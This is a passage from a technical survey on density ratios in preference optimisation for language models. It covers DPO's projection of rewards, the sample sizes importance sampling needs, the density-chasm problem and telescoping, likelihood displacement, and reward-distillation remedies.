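All of these guarantees assume a model flexible enough to match the target ratio. Otherwise, as Gopalan and colleagues found, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express, with weights set by the pair counts. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, and let $p_r$ be the preference probability that a reward $r$ implies. With unlimited labels, DPO returns the implicit reward that solves

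$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_{r}(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $r^*$ here stands for the true reward, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities, and $r$ ranges over the rewards that some setting of the model's parameters can express.

The previous section's three-response counterexample, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, shows how much the counts can matter. Near the starting point, its policy can express only rewards of the form $\alpha\cdot(1,-1,0)$. If the data contain only comparisons of the first and third responses, the fit must reproduce their reward gap of 1, so $\alpha=1$, which is the failure already described. Comparing only the first and second gives $\alpha=-0.5$, and comparing only the second and third gives $\alpha=-2$. Three clean datasets about the same preferences thus give three different policies,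 and only the second matches reinforcement learning on the true reward, which gives $\alpha=-0.5$.

The reference model in this example is uniform over the three responses, so no density ratio can exceed 3. Earlier work had treated a bound of this kind as a condition for DPO to succeed. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage by the reference model is not enough for DPO to succeed. Their analysis is local and holds for large $\beta$, when the policy stays close to where it started.

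AuxDPO corrects this by adding a free number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The vector of these numbers must lie in the null space of a matrix of the reference model's gradients, so adding it to the reward would not change the result of reinforcement learning. In the example, the permitted additions have the form $(a,a,b)$. Subtracting 1 from each true reward gives $(1,2,0)$, which equals $-0.5\cdot(1,-1,0)+(1.5,1.5,0)$. The fit is now exact, and $\alpha$ is $-0.5$ for any mix of comparisons that links all three responses.

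In practice, AuxDPO enforces the restriction through a penalty. A large model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, in which case generally only $\delta=0$ satisfies the restriction exactly. AuxDPO can then use a nonzero $\delta$ only because the penalty is soft, and the theory does not cover soft penalties. Gopalan and colleagues still measured large gains from AuxDPO when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the exam itself, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0.

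### Splitting the ratio by token or by turn

The density ratio of a response is a product over its tokens, so a method can also match it token by token. *TokenRatio* pairs the tokens of the preferred response and the other response at each position and applies the SBA loss to each pair. Positions past the end of the shorter response contribute nothing. Because the two tokens in a pair follow different text, the terms that depend only on the preceding text, which cancel in DPO, remain here. The method estimates the remaining factor either with a small extra network or from KL divergences between the two models. It averaged 70.5 on the six Llama 3 benchmarks, against 66.2 for DPO. The derivation assumes that a preference for a whole response carries over to each of its tokens, given the text before it.

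Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, split the ratio by turn for agents that repeatedly act and observe. They raise each turn's ratio to a power, using a larger power for turns to which the reference model gave low probability per token, because they think it has learnt these turns least well. The weighted product is no longer a ratio of two probability distributions. To get a usable loss, they also make the approximation that the ideal policy gives the chosen actions a probability near 1. On unseen household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way earned an average reward of 90.1, against 88.8 for DIL and 86.6 for a DPO-based method. Without the turn weights it earned 89.3, a difference about as large as the spread between training runs.

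## How much data does a density ratio need?

The guarantees in the previous section assume unlimited data. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the distance between the two distributions. This result is simplest for importance sampling, which uses the ratio as a weight. In that setting the ratio is exact, and the only difficulty is that the samples come from a distribution other than the target.

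### The exponential of the KL divergence

From $n$ outputs of the reference model, importance sampling estimates the policy's average of a quantity $f$ as

$$\hat I_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(y_i)\,w(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that, in many practical cases, about $e^L$ samples are both necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, where $L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

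$L$ is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, so an output typical of the policy has a ratio near $e^L$, which means the reference model produces it about $e^L$ times less often than the policy does. A reference sample much smaller than $e^L$ contains almost none of these outputs, and reweighting the sample can't make up for the missing ones.

The theorem has two halves. If $n=e^{L+t}$ for some $t\ge 0$, the average absolute error is at most

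$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_\pi\big(\log w> L+t/2\big)}\right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under the policy and $P_\pi$ is a probability over the policy's outputs. If instead $n=e^{L-t}$, the method fails even for $f=1$, whose average is obviously 1. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat I_n(1)\ge 1-\delta\big)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_\pi\big(\log w\le L-t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

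Both bounds contain the probability that the log-ratio is far from its mean. When the log-ratio's spread is small compared with $L$, these probabilities fall quickly toward zero as $t$ grows, and the estimate goes from useless to accurate as $\log n$ passes $L$. This cut-off is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. The constants are also loose. Reducing $e^{-t/4}$ to 0.05 takes $t=12$, or about 160,000 times $e^L$ samples, and Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to derive bounds that practitioners could use directly.

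One of their examples compares two binomial distributions. We can picture them as counts of heads in 100 tosses, with a fair coin as the reference and a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time as the target. $L$ is 8.2 nats, and $e^L$ is about 3,700. The log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the sample size is about 80 at one standard deviation below $L$ and about 180,000 at one standard deviation above.

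The same threshold holds if we divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This version is useful for the ideal policy $\pi^*$, whose weights are $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, because the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels.

### The variance of the weights

Textbooks usually judge importance sampling by its variance. The weights average 1 under the reference model, so their variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1.$$

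This quantity is the *chi-squared divergence* of the policy from the reference model. In the toy problem with outputs A, B and C, the second moment $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]$ is 2.41 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.41. The rare output C accounts for 59 per cent of the second moment.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's outputs, and the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so large ratios dominate it. Because the logarithm is concave, $e^{L}\le 1+\chi^2$, and the gap can be very large or even infinite. For the two coins, a variance calculation gives a sample size of about 2.8 million, while $e^L$ is 3,700. If the reference is a normal distribution with variance 1 and the target is one with variance 2, their KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but $\pi^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ doesn't shrink in the tails, so the variance of the weights is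 infinite. Language models with a maximum output length have finitely many outputs, all with positive probability, so their chi-squared divergence is always finite, though it can still be far too large to be useful.

The number of samples needed depends on what we want to average. Averaging a quantity as variable as the ratio itself takes about $\chi^2$ samples, while about $e^L$ can be enough for less variable quantities. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, supports both counts with the same argument. Importance sampling replaces $N$ equal weights with $N$ unequal ones. The most unequal choice puts all the weight on one sample, and its KL divergence from equal weights is $\log N$. A sample of size $N$ therefore cannot represent a KL divergence much above $\log N$. The same argument limits the chi-squared divergence to $N-1$. However, Li, Reimann and colleagues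 (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that the two criteria give the same growth rates for estimating the probability of rare events in systems with weak noise.

The *effective sample size* expresses the loss as a number of samples. The usual definition is $1/\sum_i \hat w_i^2$, where the $\hat w_i$ are the weights rescaled to sum to 1. It equals $N$ when the weights are equal and 1 when all but one of them are zero. In the toy problem it is about $N/2.41$ for large samples, so 1,000 reference samples are equivalent to about 415 from the policy. Sanz-Alonso suggests a KL version, $N/\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\hat w\|\text{uniform}))$, for problems where the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The two can differ a lot. If one weight out of 100 is half the total and the rest share the other half equally, the usual definition gives about 4 and the KL version gives about 20.

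### The numbers for text

The KL divergence between two language models is the sum, over positions in the output, of the average KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) write out the proof in *Sparse but Critical*, using the fact that the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Over 500 tokens, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats, and $e^5$ is about 150. At 0.1 nats per token, the total is 50 nats, and $e^{50}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$.

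The log-ratio's spread also grows with length. If the tokens contribute roughly independently, the mean grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the square root of that number, and the distribution of the log-ratio approaches a normal one for long outputs. The average of $1/w$ over the policy's outputs must be 1, so a normal log-ratio must have variance $2L$. The second moment of the weights is then $e^{2L}$.

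| Nats per token (500 tokens) | KL, $L$ | $e^L$ | Standard deviation of log-ratio | Second moment of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 148 | 3.2 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 22,000 | 4.5 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ |
| 0.04 | 20 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | 6.3 | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.1 | 50 | $5.2\times10^{21}$ | 10 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

At a KL divergence of 5 nats, 150 samples are probably too few. Under the normal assumption, half of the policy's outputs have a ratio above 148, and the reference model produces such outputs about once in 1,280 samples. A sample of 150 from the reference model therefore has an 89 per cent chance of containing none of them.

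In real models, though, some tokens contribute far more to the log-ratio than others. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, at every position of the trained models' answers. It was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO, a training method without a KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL, a more constrained method. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions. In a 500-token answer from the SimpleRL model, perhaps ten tokens account for most of the log-ratio. A sum of ten large terms needn't be close to normally distributed, so the last two columns of the table are only a guide.

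The changes also cluster near the start of an answer. Meng and colleagues found the highest average divergence there, with a smaller rise at the end. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the KL divergence between models trained with reinforcement learning and their base models also peaks in the opening tokens, then drops sharply. An answer twice as long may therefore have much less than twice the KL divergence, so multiplying a per-token average by a different length could give a wrong total.

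A common defence against large weights is to cap them. The experiments in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) used the default correction in TRL, a software library for fine-tuning. This correction reweights answers because the program that samples them computes slightly different probabilities from the program that trains on them. If the weight of a whole answer exceeds 3, the correction sets it to zero. A ratio of 3 is a log ratio of 1.1 nats, or 0.0022 nats per token over 500 tokens. That limit is reasonable for two near-copies of the same model. Between a policy and its reference model, the same rule would discard the outputs that matter most. In the toy problem, it removes C and cuts the estimated average reward from 0.823 to 0.467.

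### How far fine-tuned models move

Published KL values vary so much that reweighting is easy in some cases and infeasible in others. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured KL for two small models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's answers and after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The tasks were following instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The size of the KL values suggests that they are totals for whole answers.

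| Model | Task | KL after SFT | KL after GRPO | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 61.1 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 48.4 | 4.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 1,254.7 | 70.6 | $4.6\times10^{30}$ |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 47.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 846.6 | 34.9 | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |

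These values are for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages over the initial model, so the last column gives the number of samples from the trained model needed to estimate averages under the initial one. The value in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can be different. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found the two nearly equal for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that stayed close to its starting point, and speculates that they differ more in long training runs.

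The gap between the two training methods is consistent with *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples favours the policies closest in KL to the starting model among those that solve the task, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. On Countdown, however, even GRPO moved both models well outside the range where reweighting works.

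The number of samples needed depends on whether the KL divergence is measured per token or per answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. The KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on GSM8K, but reached only 0.003 in a run on MATH (competition problems) that barely changed the policy. Reweighting would take about $10^{18}$ samples if 0.084 is an average per token, since that adds up to 42 nats over 500 tokens, but would be trivial if 0.084 is the total per answer.

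### The density chasm

The ratio has been exact so far. Learning it from samples is harder, and the standard method is to train a classifier with the logistic loss from the previous section. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, stress that this requires only samples, not the densities.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, showed how a classifier can fail to estimate a density ratio. They drew 10,000 samples from each of two normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of $10^{-6}$ and 1. The classifier's formula could express the true ratio exactly, and they found the best value of its single parameter by grid search. The estimate was still far from the true ratio, and neither bad optimisation nor a wrong model could explain the error.

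This is because the closest of the 10,000 broad samples typically lies about $10^{-4}$ from zero, a hundred times the width of the narrow distribution. Any boundary in the gap between the two sets classifies them almost perfectly, so very different ratios fit the data almost equally well. Rhodes and colleagues call this the *density-chasm problem*. When they increased the sample size exponentially, the error fell only linearly, and the same happened with other common losses.

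They generally observed the problem once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, which is a rule of thumb for the sample sizes people use. The KL divergence of the narrow distribution from the broad one is only 13.3 nats, but $e^{13.3}$ is about 600,000, sixty times the number of samples they had.

Their remedy is to cross the gap in steps. They construct intermediate distributions, or *waymarks*, between $p_0$ and $p_m$, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

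$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, which is why the method is called telescoping. Each waymark sample is a blend of one sample from each of the two end distributions, made either by weighted addition or, for discrete data, by copying some components from one and the rest from the other.

Telescoping reduces the total divergence as well as dividing it into smaller steps. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres ten units apart have a KL divergence of 50 nats. Nine evenly spaced waymarks divide the distance into ten steps of 0.5 nats each, for a total of 5 nats, because the divergence between such distributions grows with the square of the distance. In the experiment with the narrow and broad distributions, telescoping with 100 samples outperformed a single classifier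 with 100,000. On a 320-dimensional problem, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while single classifiers failed above 20 nats.

Telescoping can be inaccurate because each classifier learns from samples of two neighbouring waymarks, but the final product evaluates all of them at the same point, which may lie far from most of those samples. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, showed this with two narrow, well-separated normal distributions and three waymarks. Each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution, but the classifiers and their product were all inaccurate on samples from the two ends. They instead train one classifier to sort samples from all the distributions at once, using auxiliary distributions broad enough to overlap both ends. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density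 Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, keep the chain but let its steps become infinitely small, learn how fast the log-density changes along the path, and prove bounds on the resulting error.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs has something like a chain built in. Each update moves the policy a short way, and the next batch of samples comes from the new policy, so no single reweighting has to span the whole distance from the reference model. (Some methods also move the reference model along.)

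### What samples can establish about the KL divergence

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that holds for every method, so the chasm is not just a fault of classifiers. Suppose we know $p$ completely, have only $N$ samples from $q$, and want a lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ that is correct with high probability whatever the two distributions are. Such a bound can almost never exceed $\ln N$. Ten thousand samples can guarantee at most 9.2 nats, and a million at most 13.8.

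The proof replaces $q$ with a mixture $\tilde q$ that draws from $q$ with probability $1-1/N$ and from $p$ with probability $1/N$. Then $p/\tilde q$ is at most $N$ everywhere, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\tilde q)$ is at most $\ln N$. But with probability at least one quarter, all $N$ samples from $\tilde q$ come from the $q$ part, and they are then distributed exactly like $N$ samples from $q$. A method that gives more than $\ln N$ on samples from $q$ would therefore overestimate $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\tilde q)$ too often.

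*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for when only samples from both distributions are available. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends this kind of limit from KL to a wider family of divergences.

The decoy works because nobody knows the denominator. For a language model we know it exactly, so no one can secretly mix something else into it. Suppose the numerator is an unknown distribution $p$, such as the answers of human experts, and we have samples from it. If we fine-tune a model $\pi_\theta$ on some of the samples and average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the rest, the expected result is less than $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi_\theta)$. The average is therefore a lower bound in expectation, and it can far exceed $\ln N$ if the fit is good. McAllester and Stratos similarly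 recommend estimating mutual information, a measure of dependence that is itself a KL divergence, from the prediction losses of fitted models. Their approach gives up the formal guarantee but can handle large values.

For language models, then, the exponential cost applies to two activities. One is reweighting one model's samples to stand for another's, as when someone estimates a new policy's average reward from a fixed set of reference answers. The other is learning a ratio from two sets of samples by telling them apart. (Theorists of alignment put related requirements on the data under the name of coverage.)

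Averaging the log-ratio over the policy's own samples takes far fewer samples than reweighting reference samples. Both probabilities can be computed for each sample, and the logarithm of their ratio has a modest spread. If the log-ratio is normal and the KL divergence is 50 nats, the standard deviation is 10 nats, so 100 policy samples give the KL divergence to within about 1 nat. Reweighting 100 reference samples would be useless in this case. This is how *Retaining by Doing* could report a divergence of 1,254.7 nats from 100 evaluation examples, although $\ln 100$ is only 4.6. A KL penalty in training relies on the same kind of average.

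### The same exponential in preference labels

Methods such as DPO learn from comparisons without reweighting samples, but they also need many labels to estimate large ratios. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 5 between two answers means that people prefer the better one with probability 0.993. For a gap of 10, the probability is 0.99995. If we collect 100 labels on the same pair, they all agree about half the time with a gap of 5 and almost always with a gap of 10, so a unanimous result is only weak evidence for the larger gap. It would take about 450 unanimous labels on one pair to favour the larger gap by 20 to 1.

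The general formula closely resembles the one for importance sampling. With $n$ labels on a pair, the variance of the estimated gap $g$ is about

$$\frac{1}{n\,\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))}=\frac{e^{g}+2+e^{-g}}{n}.$$

| Reward gap | Preference probability | Labels for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

Estimating a large reward gap $g$ takes roughly $e^g$ labels because, much as before, all the information about the gap's size comes from rare events, in this case the occasional vote for the worse answer. The problem is worse for density ratios when $\beta$ is small, because a reward gap is $\beta$ times a difference in log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 5 corresponds to a difference of 50 nats.

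Intermediate answers help in the same way as waymarks. If two answers' rewards differ by 10 and a third answer's reward lies halfway between them, about 300 labels on each of the two smaller gaps estimate the full difference as precisely as 22,000 labels comparing the original two directly. A trained model can also reduce the number of labels needed, because similar answers share parameters and so labels on one pair inform others. But that extra precision comes from the model's assumptions about which answers are alike.

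### Checking the weights

The true KL divergence is often unknown, so practitioners check the importance weights for warning signs. One check is whether $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averages close to 1 over a sample of the reference model's outputs. For two language models, the expected value is exactly 1, so a sample average far from 1 means that the sample is unrepresentative. If the ratio was learnt by a classifier, it may also mean that the fit is bad.

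The check becomes too noisy to use when the KL divergence $L$ between the two models is large, which is when it matters. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with the true ratio, the variance of the sample average is at least $(e^{L}-1)/n$. At 10 nats and 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least about 1.5, while the average should be 1. They propose limiting the log-ratio to a fixed range when computing this average, which lowers the variance but introduces a bias.

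The estimated variance of the weights is a worse guide. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which the estimated variance will probably have dropped below the tolerance. The test will then probably pass whether or not the estimate is any good. Their bound on that sample size is too large to matter in practice (about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1), but the coin example shows the same problem at realistic sizes, because a small sample there contains only small weights, which have a small variance.

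They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate once this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, this test correctly flagged the small samples. They also give a case where it fails. Suppose the reference is uniform over a large number $N$ of points, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, every weight is exactly one half, so the largest share is as small as it can be for that sample size. The problem can still be detected from the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

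Pareto tail checks, which Aki Vehtari and colleagues developed for Bayesian statistics, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and report its shape parameter $k$. A value above 0.5 suggests infinite variance, and the usual advice is to distrust the estimate when $k$ exceeds about 0.7. For text of limited length the true variance is always finite, so $k$ describes how the weights behave at the current sample size. Like the other checks, this one can only use weights that are in the sample.

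All of these checks can pass while the estimate is badly wrong. For example, a policy might copy its reference model 99 per cent of the time and otherwise produce one particular answer, to which the reference model gives a probability of $e^{-40}$. The KL divergence is only 0.34 nats. In any sample of realistic size from the reference model, every weight is 0.99, so the average is almost 1, the effective sample size is the full sample, no weight stands out, and there is no tail to fit. If the special answer has a reward of 100 and all others have 0, the policy's average reward is 1, but the estimate is 0.

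This is consistent with the $e^L$ theorem. The log-ratio here is far from concentrated around its mean, so the tail probability in the first bound stays at 0.01 until the sample is extremely large. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a rare event, which replaces $L$ with the KL divergence of the policy *conditioned on that event*. For the special answer, that divergence is 40 nats, so the required sample size is about $e^{40} \approx 2\times10^{17}$.

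Sampling from the policy finds the problem quickly. A sample of 300 outputs has a 95 per cent chance of including the special answer, whose log-ratio is about 35. Developers can run this check on any policy they have trained, but not on the ideal policy $\pi^*$, because they have no samples from it.

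## What happens when the two distributions barely overlap?

A density ratio can grow without limit as its denominator approaches zero, even when the two distributions look almost alike. Suppose two normal distributions have standard deviation 1, with one centred on 0 and the other on 0.5. The ratio of the first to the second at a point $z$ is $e^{0.125-0.5z}$, which is close to 1 near both centres but reaches 168 at $z=-10$ and has no maximum. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) used this pair as an example in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*. They showed that the largest value of the ratio governs how quickly their estimates improve with more data, so a region where the denominator is tiny slows improvement of the whole estimate.

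A language model never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, so the true ratio between two language models always has a maximum. But training only uses samples, and two sets of long answers almost never have an answer in common, so the samples are consistent with no overlap at all. A flexible model can then fit an enormous ratio on every numerator sample and a ratio near zero on every denominator sample. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this *train-loss hacking*. Under the LSIF loss, a numerator sample contributes $-r$, so a larger fitted ratio always lowers the loss. The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but it too is lowest when the ratio on numerator samples is infinite.

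Density ratio estimates can have large errors even when the true distributions are close. Kato and Teshima drew 1,000 samples from each of two 50-dimensional normal distributions whose centres were one unit apart, a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. A small neural network trained with LSIF had a mean squared error of 8.7, against 1.8 for an older kernel method. The network did worse because it was flexible enough to fit the two samples separately, not because of the density chasm that Rhodes and colleagues described, which appears at around 20 nats.

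### Preferences without a dissenting vote

DPO has the same weakness. Its loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. Labels from annotators who chose the other response normally limit the margin, because a large margin gives those labels a very high loss. If one response is always preferred, the best-fitting margin is infinite.

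Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that most preference data look unanimous, because datasets often contain only one label per pair. In the toy problem with outputs A, B and C, people prefer C to B 88 per cent of the time, but a dataset with a single comparison of the two will show one of them winning every time.

Suppose no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. Then every policy that minimises the DPO loss provably makes the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's infinite in every pair. The weight $\beta$ can slow this down but can't prevent it. Many different policies reach the minimum, because a policy only has to give the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones more than zero. For example, if the dataset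 contains only one comparison, in which B beat A, a policy that always produces B has zero loss. So does a policy that produces B once in a thousand answers and C the rest of the time, although the dataset contains no information about C. In a real model, C could be gibberish.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Training may not reach a bad minimum even when one exists. If each response has its own adjustable score, as in the theorem, and the data contain a single pair, gradient descent always makes the preferred response more likely, because the change in its log-probability is proportional to $1-\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, which is positive. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. The DPO loss does not prevent this because it depends only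 on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's falls by 30, the difference grows by 20 and the loss decreases.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement* and reproduced it by training models with DPO on one prompt whose preferred and rejected answers were single words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The experiment showed that likelihood displacement does not require limited model capacity, long answers or many training examples, which earlier explanations had blamed.

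Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state (a vector) by that token's own vector. If the state is a single number $h$, and the tokens "Yes", "No" and "Never" have coefficients of 1, −1 and −2, then the score of "No" minus the score of "Never" is $-h+2h=h$, so training the model to prefer "No" raises $h$. Raising $h$ by 1 changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −2, so "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

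For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES). The higher the score for a pair of responses, the more the probability of the preferred one tends to fall. On UltraFeedback, training on the pairs with the highest scores sharply lowered the probability of preferred responses, and training on the pairs with the lowest scores raised it. Edit distance, an earlier candidate for measuring similarity, did not predict the effect.

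Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but it did not in a safety experiment by Razin et al. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70 per cent of the pairs for the two models they tested, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of both, and the refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores worked better, raising the refusal rate above its starting level.

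Newer papers still report the problem. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses can fall during DPO training of Pythia-410M. In a vision-language model, *ACPO* (2026) measured an implicit reward of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones, so nearly all of the margin of 27 came from pushing the rejected responses down. The reward for preferred responses had risen and then declined, but at +2 they were still more likely than under the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to DPO's tendency to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

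Another remedy changes the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance, each defined by a function $f$ of the density ratio. It proves that the penalty can mitigate displacement only if $f$ is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. The usual function for KL, $t\log t$, is lowest at about 0.37. SquaredPO, a loss that meets the condition, reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. However, preventing displacement doesn't necessarily make a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original after correction for multiple tests.

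### Fitting a finite reward gap

Fisch and colleagues deal with the infinite margin by giving the policy a finite number to match. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$ on the preference data. They then take pairs of responses and fit the policy's implicit reward gap, $m_\theta$, to the reward model's gap, $m_r$, by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(m_\theta-m_r)^2\big].$$

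If the reward gap is 2, the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 2 and rises on either side. When the pairs cover every possible response, the minimiser is provably the ideal policy for $r$ under the KL-regularised objective, even without the Bradley-Terry model.

Distillation leaves two problems. First, the reward model learns from the same unanimous labels, so its gaps would also grow if nothing restrained them. But developers can regularise a separate reward model in the usual ways and choose its size independently of the policy's, which is the argument for distillation. Second, the loss still constrains only differences, so with a finite set of pairs, both responses can lose probability together to responses outside the data. This is why the theorem requires full coverage.

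A second version adds a penalty $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which does constrain the level, because it rises when the policy stops producing what the reference model produces. Adding this penalty to plain DPO is enough to make the optimal margin finite. In a simplified analysis of one pair, the optimal margin is $m=\log(\beta/\gamma-1)$. When $\gamma$ is a tenth of $\beta$, this margin is 2.2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.9. The target is the same for every pair, however strong the real preference is.

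The experiments test robustness to biased data more than divergence itself. Fisch and colleagues trained PaLM-2-XS to summarise posts, using preference sets in which they controlled how often the longer summary won, and scored the results with a reward model that tends to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO. The best of them chose among five reward models trained on data with different length biases. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without distillation brought no comparable benefit. On dialogue data without an artificial bias, the five-model version did only slightly better than DPO, beating the starting model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons against DPO's 64.2 per cent.

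### DDRO and its unbounded gradient

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), by Higuchi and Suzuki, shows most clearly what an unbounded ratio does to training. It learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Let $p^+$ be the distribution of good responses to a prompt and $p^-$ the distribution of bad ones. DDRO assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\alpha\,p^+ + (1-\alpha)\,p^-,$$

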